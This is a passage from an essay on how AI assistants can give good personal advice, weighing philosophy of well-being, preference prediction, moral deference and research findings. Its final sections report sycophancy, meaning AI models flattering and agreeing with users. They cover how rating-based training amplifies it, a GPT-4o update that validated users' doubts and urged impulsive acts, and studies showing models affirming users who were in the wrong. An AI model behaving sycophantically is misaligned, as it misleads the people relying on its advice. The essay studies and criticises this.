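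She can change other figures besides her chance of finishing. If her employer agreed to hold her job open, dropping out would be less of a disaster, worth perhaps 3.

| | Chance of finishing | Value of dropping out | Value of enrolling | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 40% | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| With the study arrangement | 70% | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| With her job held open | 40% | 3 | 5.8 | 5 |

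If her employer holds her job open, enrolling is the better choice even if her study habits don't improve. A conversation with her manager could therefore reverse the recommendation.

An assistant that told Dana only "stay in your job" would be giving the correct answer for the first row and hiding the other two. She also couldn't correct an estimate she never saw. If she left one of the evening courses because her father was dying, that is weak evidence about whether she would finish this one, and the assistant should raise its estimate once she mentions it. At 40%, the estimate is only ten points below the break-even, and nobody can predict her chance of finishing that precisely from a few messages.

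The study arrangement also bears on the dispute about Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith came to think that, in the sense that matters for what people ought to do, they can do something later only if wanting it now would lead them to do it. If nothing Dana resolved in January would get her through the second-year exams, finishing isn't yet an option for her in that sense. An arrangement that keeps her to her January decision can make finishing an option. An advisor therefore has good reason to spend less time predicting whether she will follow through and more time helping her arrange to do so.

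Hearing a low estimate can also lower Dana's chances of finishing. Suppose she would otherwise have a 55% chance, which makes enrolling slightly better than staying, but the assistant tells her 40%. She enrols anyway, but when she fails the first test, she remembers the figure and decides it was right about her. If this happens often enough to people like her, only 40% of them finish, and the estimate looks accurate. If she stays instead, nobody learns whether she would have finished.

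An inflated estimate might help Dana for the same reason, and Feldman's argument seems to permit one. But she needs an honest figure to decide whether to give up a secure job, and if the assistant inflates its figures to encourage her, she can't rely on any of them. It would do better to tell her that its estimate is only 40% mostly because of the two courses she dropped and the agency shifts, and that it would expect about 70% with the arrangement, so she can see how to improve her chances.

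### How an assistant learns about the person

To get the 40% and the values of 10, 5 and 0, the assistant can ask Dana questions, keep a record of earlier conversations, help her spell out what she values, or predict her wishes from data about her and people like her.

The simplest way for an assistant to learn about the person is to ask, though OpenAI's staff found ChatGPT too quick to start analysing. The most useful questions for estimating whether Dana will finish are about what she has done: why she left the evening courses, and when she last kept up something difficult for a year.

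A record of earlier conversations saves a user from repeating herself if the assistant uses it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tested whether language models follow preferences that a user stated or implied earlier in a long conversation. The models generally did better when the user had stated more preferences. The tests used older models, including Claude 3 and some from Mistral, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

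The kind of information an assistant has may matter more than the amount. For example, it helps more to know that Dana hates working weekends than to know that she is conscientious. *PACIFIC* (2026) compared several kinds of information on the same set of test cases. A model was right 82.5% of the time when it had examples of preferences the user had stated, and 48.3% of the time when it had only a description of the user's personality traits. Adding traits to the stated preferences brought no improvement.

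An assistant may not change its advice much when you tell it what you want. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gave clinical language models statements of patients' preferences. The models differed in the values they favoured by default and in how much a stated preference changed their answers. The experiment used English prompts and American medical norms, and its results may not carry over to careers. If they do, Dana could tell two assistants that security matters most to her and find that only one changes its advice.

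### Asking people what they value

"Security" is in any case a vague thing to tell an assistant. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces a way to get more specific answers. A chatbot interviews people about what they think is important in a particular situation and turns their answers into "values cards". Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the paper defines values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are "not merely instrumental". Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend wants it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because the person cherishes it.

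In an interview like this, Dana's "security" might turn out to mean being able to leave work immediately when her mother is ill. That is specific enough for an assistant to help her find out whether the new job would allow it. They may also find that her present job, with its fixed rota, doesn't.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion. Participants also judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph" that developers could use as a training target. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and the researchers report that people came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

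The method was designed to find a standard for AI models that many people could share, so the trial didn't test whether it improves advice to one person. People would probably also rate a chatbot highly if it described their values as a little nobler than the ones they live by, so feeling well represented doesn't show that the description is accurate. And even a perfect account of Dana's values wouldn't show whether she is likely to finish, which is half of the information needed for the calculation.

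### Predicting what people would want

Doctors face an extreme version of this problem when a patient can't speak. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that in many parts of the world, the relative who decides must try to choose what the patient would have chosen. Relatives are often wrong about this, and many find the responsibility very stressful.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a statistical model that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. It would use large surveys to link people's treatment preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion, and then estimate what a particular patient would probably choose. Critics objected that this bases the decision on people who resemble the patient rather than on the patient's own values. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues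 (2026) defend a more personal version that would further train a language model on the patient's own emails, health records and other writing. They haven't yet completed and tested a detailed prototype.

The nearest thing to a test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), in which Starke and colleagues applied other machine-learning methods to data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing. They trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used demographic data, one used information that health records are likely to contain, and one used richer information about individual preferences. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%. How impressive this is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, a model that predicted "yes" for everybody would be 65% accurate. Still, all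 three models, even the one using only demographic data, were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which language models used interviews with people to predict their answers to questions, about 85% as accurately as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that those models were given the interview transcripts when they made their predictions. The personalised predictor would instead be trained on years of someone's writing, and she expects this to be less accurate.

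Marchegiani's main objection is that if the patient's writing reveals what they would want, the family can read it and doesn't need a prediction. If the writing doesn't reveal this, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population and present the result as if it were personal. Training also removes information about who the patient was talking to, when, and whether they were joking. She would prefer a system that finds the relevant passages and quotes them with their date and source.

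The dilemma overlooks cases where there are many weak clues but no revealing statement. If Dana has chosen the safer of two options nine times out of ten, no single choice proves much, but together they are good evidence of how she usually decides. Statistical models are good at combining such clues. Even so, Marchegiani's suggestion works better for Dana. Preference predictors are meant for people who can't answer, when the alternative is an anxious relative's guess. Dana can answer, so an assistant can show her the ten choices and ask what she makes of them.

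Preference prediction would also fall short of ideal advice even if it were perfect, because it aims at what a person would choose, and Lonnie would have chosen the milk. Predicting what Dana would say she wants also differs from predicting whether she will still be studying in eighteen months. The tests of these predictors measure what people say or prefer, not whether they carry out a difficult plan.

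### The risk of holding people to their past

Every method except asking relies on a record of the past, and people change. Earp and colleagues discuss an objection by Bishop, who thinks predictors extrapolate linearly from old data and can't allow for spiritual insights or the influence of family love. They answer that relatives also rely on old memories, and that a predictor could include data from the past few weeks. This is a fair answer for an unconscious patient, but it is less convincing for Dana, who may have changed in ways she could explain if the assistant asked.

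Suppose Dana told the assistant three years ago, after a bad week, that she could never go back to studying. If the assistant lowers its estimate because of this without telling her, she can't object. Showing her the sentence and its date lets her say whether it was only about that week or is still true.

The problem gets worse as she relies on the assistant more. Suppose it has recommended the cautious option for five years because she seemed cautious, and she has mostly agreed. When it next estimates what she is like, it will count all those choices as evidence, including the many it suggested. The advice will seem to fit her better each year, partly because she has been adapting to it. An assistant could limit this by giving less weight to choices that followed its recommendations, and more to choices she made before asking or against its advice.

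### When an advisor may question what someone values

So far the assistant has taken Dana's values as given or tried to find out what they are, but some people's values serve them badly. *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, by the philosopher Valerie Tiberius, gives the example of Jane, who values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels. She has no talent for it, and it will bring her only frustration. On Tiberius's theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils values that suit her emotionally and that she can realise together. Jane could fulfil hers better in another art, or by finding the creative side of something she does well.

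Should a friend tell her so? Being right about Jane isn't enough, according to Tiberius, because interfering has costs of its own. It can hurt her and damage the friendship, and a friend who criticises too much won't hear about the next problem. Tiberius thinks that someone may discount another person's values for that person's own good when

1. the values really are harmful,
2. the person could change,
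3. the two have a suitable relationship, which depends on trust, intimacy, skill in communicating and how closely their lives are connected, and
4. the helper is well placed to know all this.

The conditions become stricter as the help becomes more intrusive. Advice is less intrusive than withdrawing support or using force, so an AI that only advises has more room to question someone's values than one that acts for them. The second condition also raises the same issue as the Professor Procrastinate case. If Jane will never give up writing, trying to talk her out of it may do no good, however much better off she would be as a potter.

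An AI assistant may communicate well and may know a lot about Jane from her messages. But it doesn't share her life, and it won't have to live with the consequences if she abandons writing and regrets it. Knowing a lot about someone can also mislead an advisor. Tiberius points out that many parents care about their children's welfare more than anything else and still give poor advice, because they see the children they used to know. An assistant with a long memory of Jane could similarly base its advice on who she used to be.

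Tiberius allows that a therapist can manage with less intimate knowledge of a person than a friend has, because training and general knowledge of psychology make up for some of the gap. An assistant also has broad general knowledge and a partial view of the person, so a therapist may be a better comparison than a friend. But unlike an assistant, a therapist has professional duties to the patient and has more to go on than typed messages.

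General knowledge can fail in the cases where someone most needs advice. Tiberius describes Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church rejects his sexuality. She would be inclined to suggest a different church. But Joe may be unable to stop believing that living as a gay man would damn him, or may not care much about romance. The suggestion might only convince him that she doesn't understand his faith, and he would lose one of the few people he can talk to about it. In *Benefitting Friends and Idealized Theories of Well-Being*, a 2013 talk at Oxford University, Tiberius noted that wanting to help someone doesn't give you a better view of their ideal self than they have.

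She advises helpers who are unsure to start with what almost everyone values, such as health, friendship and security, and to be cautious beyond that. An assistant can safely tell Dana that three more years of broken sleep would be bad for her. If it suspects that she cares too much about security, it should ask what she fears would happen without it, and keep her score of 5 for staying unless she changes it.

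## Giving advice the person can accept as their own

An assistant could be right about Dana's habits, chances and values and still give her advice that doesn't appeal to her. Suppose it recommends the course, with agency shifts only in the holidays and fixed days for studying with another student. Dana checks the figures and can't find a mistake, but she feels nothing when she pictures herself in the new job.

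### The alienation objection

Railton himself thought that a theory of a person's good had to take reactions like this seriously. In "Facts and Values" he wrote that anything intrinsically valuable for someone must be linked to something they find "in some degree compelling or attractive", or would find so "if he were rational and aware". A conception of someone's good that might fail to engage him in any such way would be "intolerably alienated". Fanciullo notes in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that philosophers often cite this remark but disagree about what it requires.

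The objection applies only to what is "intrinsically valuable", meaning valuable for its own sake. Lonnie had no appetite for clear fluids, but they were only a means to feeling better, which he cared about. Dana doesn't have to find the exams attractive either. Her case is more troubling because the exams are a means to a job that doesn't appeal to her.

The words "if he were rational and aware" also allow for advice that Railton's idealised Dana would find compelling but that leaves the actual Dana unmoved.

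Rosati asks for more. In "Internalism and the Good for a Person" (1996), she defends the view that something can be good for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it. This is easy to satisfy if any conditions count. Hypnosis might make Dana care about collecting bus tickets, but that wouldn't make bus tickets good for her. So Rosati restricts the conditions. Roughly, something can be good for a person only if

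1. there are conditions under which she would care about it for her actual self, while thinking of her actual situation as one she was about to enter, and
2. in ordinary optimal conditions, she would care about what she would want under those conditions.

On a calm day off, Dana would probably give some weight to what she would want after talking to twenty people who had retrained, but none to what she would want under hypnosis. She might well hesitate to give weight to what she would want after living through hundreds of lives. If an assistant tells her only that a fully informed Dana would want the course, it hasn't given her any reason to care what that person wants.

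Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for internalism succeeds and that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with her two-part version of it.

Fanciullo keeps Railton's thought but asks for less than many of its defenders, who think a person has to value something for it to be good for them. He imagines someone who constantly enjoys eating, dancing and reading but never values these experiences. It is hard to believe that her life goes no better than one spent staring emotionlessly at a wall. Infants can't value anything in the relevant sense either, but their health is surely good for them. Fanciullo requires only "affective engagement", some positive feeling connected with the thing. In his example, Ann finds her job tedious and meaningless, her family manipulative and her religion demeaning. Nothing connected with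 any of them appeals to her, so it would be absurd to insist that they are good for her.

An advisor doesn't have to settle this dispute, but Fanciullo's version suggests a useful question. The assistant can ask Dana when she last did work similar to the new job. She may remember an afternoon when she forgot to look at the clock, even though she may have nothing to say when asked whether she values the job.

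Advice can also feel alien because it fits a side of the person that she dislikes. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, though people may have ideals that conflict with those motivations. If Dana is timid and wishes she weren't, cautious advice will suit her temperament but disappoint her. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can count among their motivations. An advisor can easily take those ideals into account, since Dana's wish to be bolder is as much a fact about her as her timidity.

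### Advice that fails to persuade

An AI that only advises can't force Dana to pursue a goal that isn't her own, because she can always reject its advice. But if she can't see the point of the advice, she will either ignore it or follow it on trust.

If she ignores the advice, she may miss out on something good for her, as Lonnie would have if he had ordered the milk. But her coldness towards it is some evidence against it, because people often know things about themselves that they can't easily put into words. The assistant should ask what puts her off. She might realise that she likes nursing for the company, and that in the new job she would sit alone at a screen all day.

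If she follows the advice on trust, her consent makes the decision hers, but it doesn't make the job appeal to her, and she may still spend two years pursuing something that never engages her.

Following a plan on trust can also make it less likely to work. On the invented figures used earlier, the study arrangement gave Dana a 70% chance of finishing the course. Suppose her study partner moves away in March. If Dana understands that the arrangement works because someone expects her to turn up, she finds another partner. If she was only following instructions, she lets the arrangement lapse, and her overall chance of finishing is 45%.

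$$\text{with understanding: } 10 \times 0.70 = 7 \qquad \text{on trust: } 10 \times 0.45 = 4.5$$

Staying is worth 5, so enrolling is the better choice for Dana if she sees the reasons for it and the worse choice if she doesn't. The assistant would then be wrong to recommend the course without making sure she understood why. Other advice, such as to apply before the fee goes up in June, works just as well if she takes it on trust, because she has to act on it only once.

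### How much of the thinking to leave to Dana

At a minimum, an assistant can give her facts, such as the cost of the course and the share of students who finish. She can check these elsewhere, and they are useful to her whatever she cares about. But after a late shift she may read a page of accurate figures and be no closer to a decision.

The assistant can help more by setting out her options and describing how the late shifts, the day ward and the course would each affect her income, her sleep and her ability to leave work when her mother is ill. This connects the facts to her life without ranking the options, and the assistant may include one she hadn't considered. It still chooses which consequences to mention, so she should be able to add some of her own.

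Asking questions leaves more of the thinking to her. The assistant might ask what she would miss about nursing after a year away. The assistant can't look up the answer, and any conclusion she draws from it will be her own.

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai 2024) explains the advantage by distinguishing deference from inspiration. Suppose Rahij notices that it is raining. If he tells Sonja and she believes him because she trusts him, that is deference. If he points at the window and she sees the rain for herself, that is inspiration. Inspiration works even when the speaker is unreliable. For example, Sonja and Rahij regularly joke that the other has messed up the statistics in a new paper, and one day the joke makes Sonja think back over her draft and find a real mistake. In the same way, an assistant's question can help Dana even if it comes from a wrong guess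 about her.

But Dana can't work out the course's completion rate by answering questions if she has never seen it. Questions can also steer her toward a particular answer while seeming to invite reflection, as in "Do you really want to be doing this at 60?"

A recommendation with reasons is quicker than questions alone. The assistant might say that Dana should apply for the day ward first, because most of her complaints are about the hours and she loses nothing by applying. Dana can then dispute a particular premise, perhaps by pointing out that the day ward has a manager she can't stand. If the assistant had only asked questions, she might never have learned what it thought, and so couldn't have corrected it. Lang (2025) acknowledges in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that the reasons a language model gives may differ from the process that produced its answer. But Dana mostly needs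 to judge whether the stated reasons support the advice, and she can still do that.

The remaining case is a recommendation taken on trust, such as "don't hand in your notice this week". People do this all the time, and Landes and colleagues point out that deference lets us know why the sky is blue without years of studying physics. If Dana would lose part of her pension by resigning before April, she can wait until May without mastering the pension rules, though she should confirm the date with her employer. Trust makes most sense when she is too tired to think, the step is easy to reverse, or someone else can check the claim. She has much less reason to trust the assistant about how much security should matter to her.

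### Applying a person's principles or questioning them

Philosophers who design AI advisors disagree about which kinds of help should come first. Most write about moral decisions, but their proposals apply fairly easily to Dana's.

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that applies the user's own principles. It is modeled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined moral judge who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, whereas the software would start from the user's beliefs. For example, someone who cares about the environment may not know which bin to put a cup in, because she doesn't know what it is made of or what happens to the contents of each bin. The software would find out and tell her which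 bin to use. It could also rank options by how closely each meets her standards.

The software's advice always has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". This directly answers the alienation objection, because the user has supplied the principles. But the advice is only as good as those principles. If Dana types "security comes first", the software will rank her present job at the top, even if the job's fixed rota prevents the kind of security she actually wants.

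Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers object that software of this kind leaves the user too passive. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement" (2020), they instead propose an assistant that questions the user. It would challenge her facts, her concepts and the logic of her arguments, and she would reach the conclusion herself. Landes and colleagues also favour this design. They argue that if an advisor gives answers without explaining them, its users will be no better at making moral decisions when it isn't available.

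Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor resembles a Socratic assistant in that it can also ask questions. Many people have no moral theory to type in, so it would ask what they find appropriate in various circumstances and work out their principles from the answers. It would then apply those principles, whereas a Socratic assistant asks questions to test them. For example, the advisor might ask "How important is security to you?", while a Socratic assistant might ask someone who values security, "Would you tell your sister to stay in a job for that reason?"

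Lang doubts that a Socratic assistant can be completely open about values, because something has to determine which questions it asks. If it keeps asking Dana what she would lose by leaving and never what she would lose by staying, it is steering her. He prefers an advisor that models both the user as she is and her aspirational self, the person she wishes to be. It would tell her what it thinks she would tell herself if she were more like that person.

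An aspirational self is close to an ideal advisor. The one large difference is that it comes from a person's own present wishes, so what it wants is less likely to seem alien to her. But the bolder self Dana admires may know no more about the course than Dana does. Lang adds that people's pictures of who they want to be are often incomplete, romanticised or contradictory, and that these pictures change.

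The changes cause what he calls the Anchoring Problem. For example, a lapsed vegetarian might ask whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The advisor reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that she doesn't. The advisor may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have changed her mind, or she may be making an excuse. If it always believes her, it will encourage excuses, but if it never does, it will hold her to values she has given up.

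Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which advisor and user give each other reasons. The advisor would ask the vegetarian what changed, and would expect more explanation if the change was abrupt, large and poorly motivated. She would have to justify the claim that her values had changed, but not the new values themselves. The advisor couldn't veto her decision, but it would keep its existing models of her if the evidence remained unclear.

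That last rule seems wrong for someone like Dana. Suppose she told the assistant in January that she wanted to leave nursing, and in May she says she wants to stay but can't explain why. People often notice that they have changed before they can explain it. An advisor that kept assuming she wanted to leave would give its own records more authority than her word. It would do better to mention the discrepancy, ask about it once, and then work from what she said in May.

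OpenAI said in its August 2025 post "What we're optimizing ChatGPT for" that when someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think the question through, by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give them an answer.

There is a good case for this, since the assistant has heard only one side of the relationship. Some of these decisions may also be what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which neither option is better and the person has to commit to one. Lang, who draws on Chang, thinks an advisor can help someone recognise a hard choice but shouldn't make it for them.

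As a general rule, though, withholding a verdict is too cautious. If a woman writes that her boyfriend has hit her twice and now reads her messages, a balanced list of pros and cons would be a bad answer. Almost any reasonable idealised version of her would want her to get somewhere safe, and the assistant should say so. Even in milder cases, withholding a verdict doesn't guarantee neutrality. If the assistant lists one reason to stay and six to leave, the user can guess what it recommends but has no stated view to argue with.

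### When the reasons can't be conveyed

Some reasons are hard to give in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. People usually make a big decision by imagining each outcome and asking how much they would like it. But someone who has never had a child can't imagine what it will be like well enough to do this, and their preferences after having one will differ from those they had when they decided.

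Paul imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say it is wonderful, but they are vampires now, and they tell you that a human can't understand. Paul thinks it would be strange to make such a personal choice by giving up your own perspective and relying on other people's reports. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become.

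The philosopher Elizabeth Harman replied in "Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony" (2015) that other people's testimony can be enough for you to know that having a child would be good for you, even if you don't know what it is like. In the same way, you can know that a surgery will help without having had it. This is right but incomplete, because parents, like people who have retrained, judge by tastes that the change helped to form. Someone without children still has to decide how much their future self's approval should count.

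An assistant can't convey what it is like to be a parent or a vampire, but it can use Rosati's second condition and ask whether, on a calm day, you would care what the changed person would want for you. Many people considering parenthood would, because they already admire parents they know and hope to become like them. Fewer would feel that way about vampires.

Retraining is a milder case because Dana can try some of it. She could spend a day with someone who does the job, or sit in on a class. She wouldn't learn what it is like to have stopped being a nurse after twenty years, but she might learn whether the new work engages her at all, which she hasn't learned from the assistant's descriptions.

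Moral questions raise a different difficulty. Suppose the college is three hours away and Dana's mother relies on her for lifts to the hospital. Dana asks the assistant whether it would be wrong to go. It says no, and she believes it without knowing why. Many philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring like this, even if the answer is correct.

In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills argues that someone who defers may gain moral knowledge but lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why an act is wrong and to judge similar cases. If Dana defers to the assistant and her mother's health gets worse in the second term, she won't be able to tell whether the answer still holds. In "Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference" (2014), Robert Howell imagines an app that answers every moral question correctly. He worries that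 a belief taken from the app would be disconnected from the user's feelings and other beliefs, so acting on it wouldn't express good character. Dana might go to college because the assistant approved, but feel guilty every time the phone rang.

Sarah McGrath raises a problem for trusting moral experts. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we have no independent way to check the answers of someone who claims to be a moral expert. We can only compare those answers with our own moral judgments, and we deferred to the expert because we doubted our judgments.

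Defenders of deference point to cases where relying on our own judgment would be worse. Paulina Sliwa, in "In Defense of Moral Testimony" (2012), argues that it is often proper to take moral advice, for instance when we know that our interests may bias us. Dana wants to go, so she has reason to distrust her conclusion that it is permissible. David Enoch's "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014) argues that if someone else is more likely to be right, and a mistake would wrong a third person, then insisting on working it out yourself puts that third person at greater risk for the sake of your own understanding.

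Enoch's argument is convincing when its premise is true, but Dana has little evidence that the assistant is more reliable than she is about what she owes her mother. Such evidence is hard to get, for the reason McGrath gives, and the assistant knows her mother only through Dana's messages. It could still help by asking who else could drive and how often the appointments are, and by suggesting that Dana talk to her mother, who may have strong views about her daughter staying for her sake.

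### Separating the decision from the reasons

An advisor can recommend what a person favours but give reasons she doesn't care about, or reason from what she cares about and recommend the opposite. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested which of these two kinds of advice people prefer. First, 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom completed a 21-item questionnaire about their values. Each participant then read eight everyday dilemmas that set two values against each other, along with replies from three AI advisors, and chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

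One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation. If a participant scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, the researchers treated the party as the option that better fit the participant's values. The table shows what the three advisors would tell this participant and how often participants chose each kind of advisor across all eight dilemmas.

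| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned on both | Go to the party | Being there shows care for your friend | 31% |
| Aligned on the decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Aligned on the reasons only | Stay home | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself | 40% |

Participants chose the advisor that shared only their reasons significantly more often than either of the others. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative if the argument for it starts from their own values. That would help an assistant that has to tell Dana something she doesn't want to hear.

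The result has a simpler explanation, however. Two of the advisors recommended the party and only one recommended staying home, so anyone who wanted to hear the case for staying home had only one advisor to choose. Participants chose an advisor that recommended the favoured option 60% of the time, but they split those choices between two advisors. The fairest test of whether reasons matter is to compare the two advisors that made the same recommendation. The rates at which participants chose them differed by about two percentage points, well within what chance would produce. A fourth advisor, which recommended staying home for the sake of the participant's career, would have helped settle the question. The researchers had written replies of that kind but showed each participant only three replies.

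Some participants may also have agreed with the advice to stay home. The questionnaire measured their general values, which Park and colleagues acknowledge may not match the decisions they would make. Someone can care more about friends than about success and still skip a party before an important presentation.

The researchers then asked participants to imagine using the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing what the advisors would say. The earlier preference faded, and no advisor was reliably ahead. Compared with the first part, preferences shifted 12.9 percentage points towards the advisor aligned on both, relative to the one aligned only on reasons. Participants could now also refuse all three advisors. They did so in 12% of cases when they would only consult the advisor, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The rates for consulting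 and acting can be compared fairly directly because the tasks were the same, but drafting involved different situations. All the choices were hypothetical.

People with clearer priorities were more likely to refuse. Park and colleagues divided participants into thirds by how strongly they ranked one value in each pair above the other. The third with the weakest preferences refused to consult any advisor 5% of the time, compared with 17% for the third with the strongest. For drafting, the figures were 16% and 41%. The analysis was exploratory, and the result has at least two plausible explanations. People who know what matters to them may see less need for advice, or they may doubt that an AI would give their priorities enough weight.

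## Keeping the AI from telling people what they want to hear

An assistant could avoid the alienation objection by recommending whatever Dana already favours. She would always find its advice appealing, but she would learn nothing from it, because an advisor that only repeats a person's own view can't correct the mistakes that make advice useful. Lonnie-Plus is worth consulting because he wants Lonnie to drink clear fluids when Lonnie himself wants milk.

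AI assistants tend to drift toward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user even when that means being less accurate or frank. Training on people's ratings can easily produce this tendency.

### How ratings turn into agreement

Suppose Dana writes that she has nearly decided on the course, and that the two evening courses she dropped don't matter because she is more motivated now. The assistant could agree that motivation matters most, or it could point out that she plans to work agency shifts during term, which will leave her little time to study.

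A rater compares the two answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons why the rater might prefer the first: it feels more supportive, or the rater happens to share Dana's belief. Say that 60% of raters choose it. By the formula given earlier, the reward model then scores the agreeable answer higher by

$$r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

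Shapira and colleagues work out how training on such scores changes an assistant in an idealised setting. If all agreeable answers have one score and all correcting answers have another, the odds that the assistant agrees become

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{0.41\,\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. An assistant that agreed half the time before training will agree 60% of the time if $\beta$ is 1, just like the raters. If $\beta$ is 5, it will agree 88% of the time. The raters only leaned towards agreement, but the assistant now agrees almost every time. The effect is much smaller if the assistant was confident to begin with. One that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to about 7%.

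To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, the highest-scoring answer was more likely to agree with the mistake when the researchers picked it from a larger set of answers, while on the rest it was less likely to.

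So the ratings favored truth over agreement on most of these questions, but the questions had known answers. Raters can't look up whether Dana should retrain, so they would probably find it harder to mark down an answer that pleases her.

Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

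OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The users who tried it before release liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. Asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to detect sycophancy, because sycophantic answers tend to please users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

Thumbs-up ratings may be especially risky because the person who asked the question also grades the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this makes sycophancy worse, since people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that agree with it. If they are right, the paid reviewers described earlier, who rate answers to strangers' questions, should give better ratings than Dana.

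### How agreement can pass for a good fit

A sycophantic answer can seem to reason from what Dana cares about. If she is leaning towards staying, the assistant tells her that staying respects how much security means to her, and if she is leaning towards the course, that the course respects her wish to be bolder. She has expressed both values, so either answer sounds as if it comes from someone who knows her well.

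One way to tell the difference is to ask which parts of the advice should depend on Dana's leaning. Her leaning is some evidence of what she wants, so it can reasonably change the value the assistant gives each outcome. It shouldn't change the price of the course, and it should hardly change her chance of finishing. In the earlier example, she had a 40% chance of finishing, so enrolling was worth 4, compared with 5 for staying. If her enthusiasm leads the assistant to raise its estimate to 55%, enrolling is worth 5.5 and the recommendation reverses. Dana would see only an encouraging estimate that seemed to account for her new motivation.

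### What agreeable advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models take the user's side and what happens to people when they do. The study appeared in *Science* in March. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of messages:

- 3,027 open-ended requests for advice,
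- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the community had judged to be in the wrong, and
- 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The paper mainly reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to mean percentage points, since the gaps on the three sets were 48, 51 and 47 points. On the requests for advice, humans affirmed the action 39% of the time, which would put the models at about 87%.

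In one of the Reddit cases, described by The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human answer explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The models affirmed the user in 51% of the Reddit cases, though the user was in the wrong in every one. Random guessing would have produced about the same result, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the models were flattering users or judging poorly. The gap on ordinary advice is better evidence that the models favour the user.

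Reddit is also a debatable standard. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an advisor, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They chose judges with no personal stake because people often treat AI as a neutral outsider. Dana's sister might affirm her more or less often than strangers would. But strangers are a reasonable comparison for an approximate advisor, which should be at least as willing as they are to disagree.

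The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of the person's actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds of chat. The table compares participants who received affirming replies with those who received disapproving ones.

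| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
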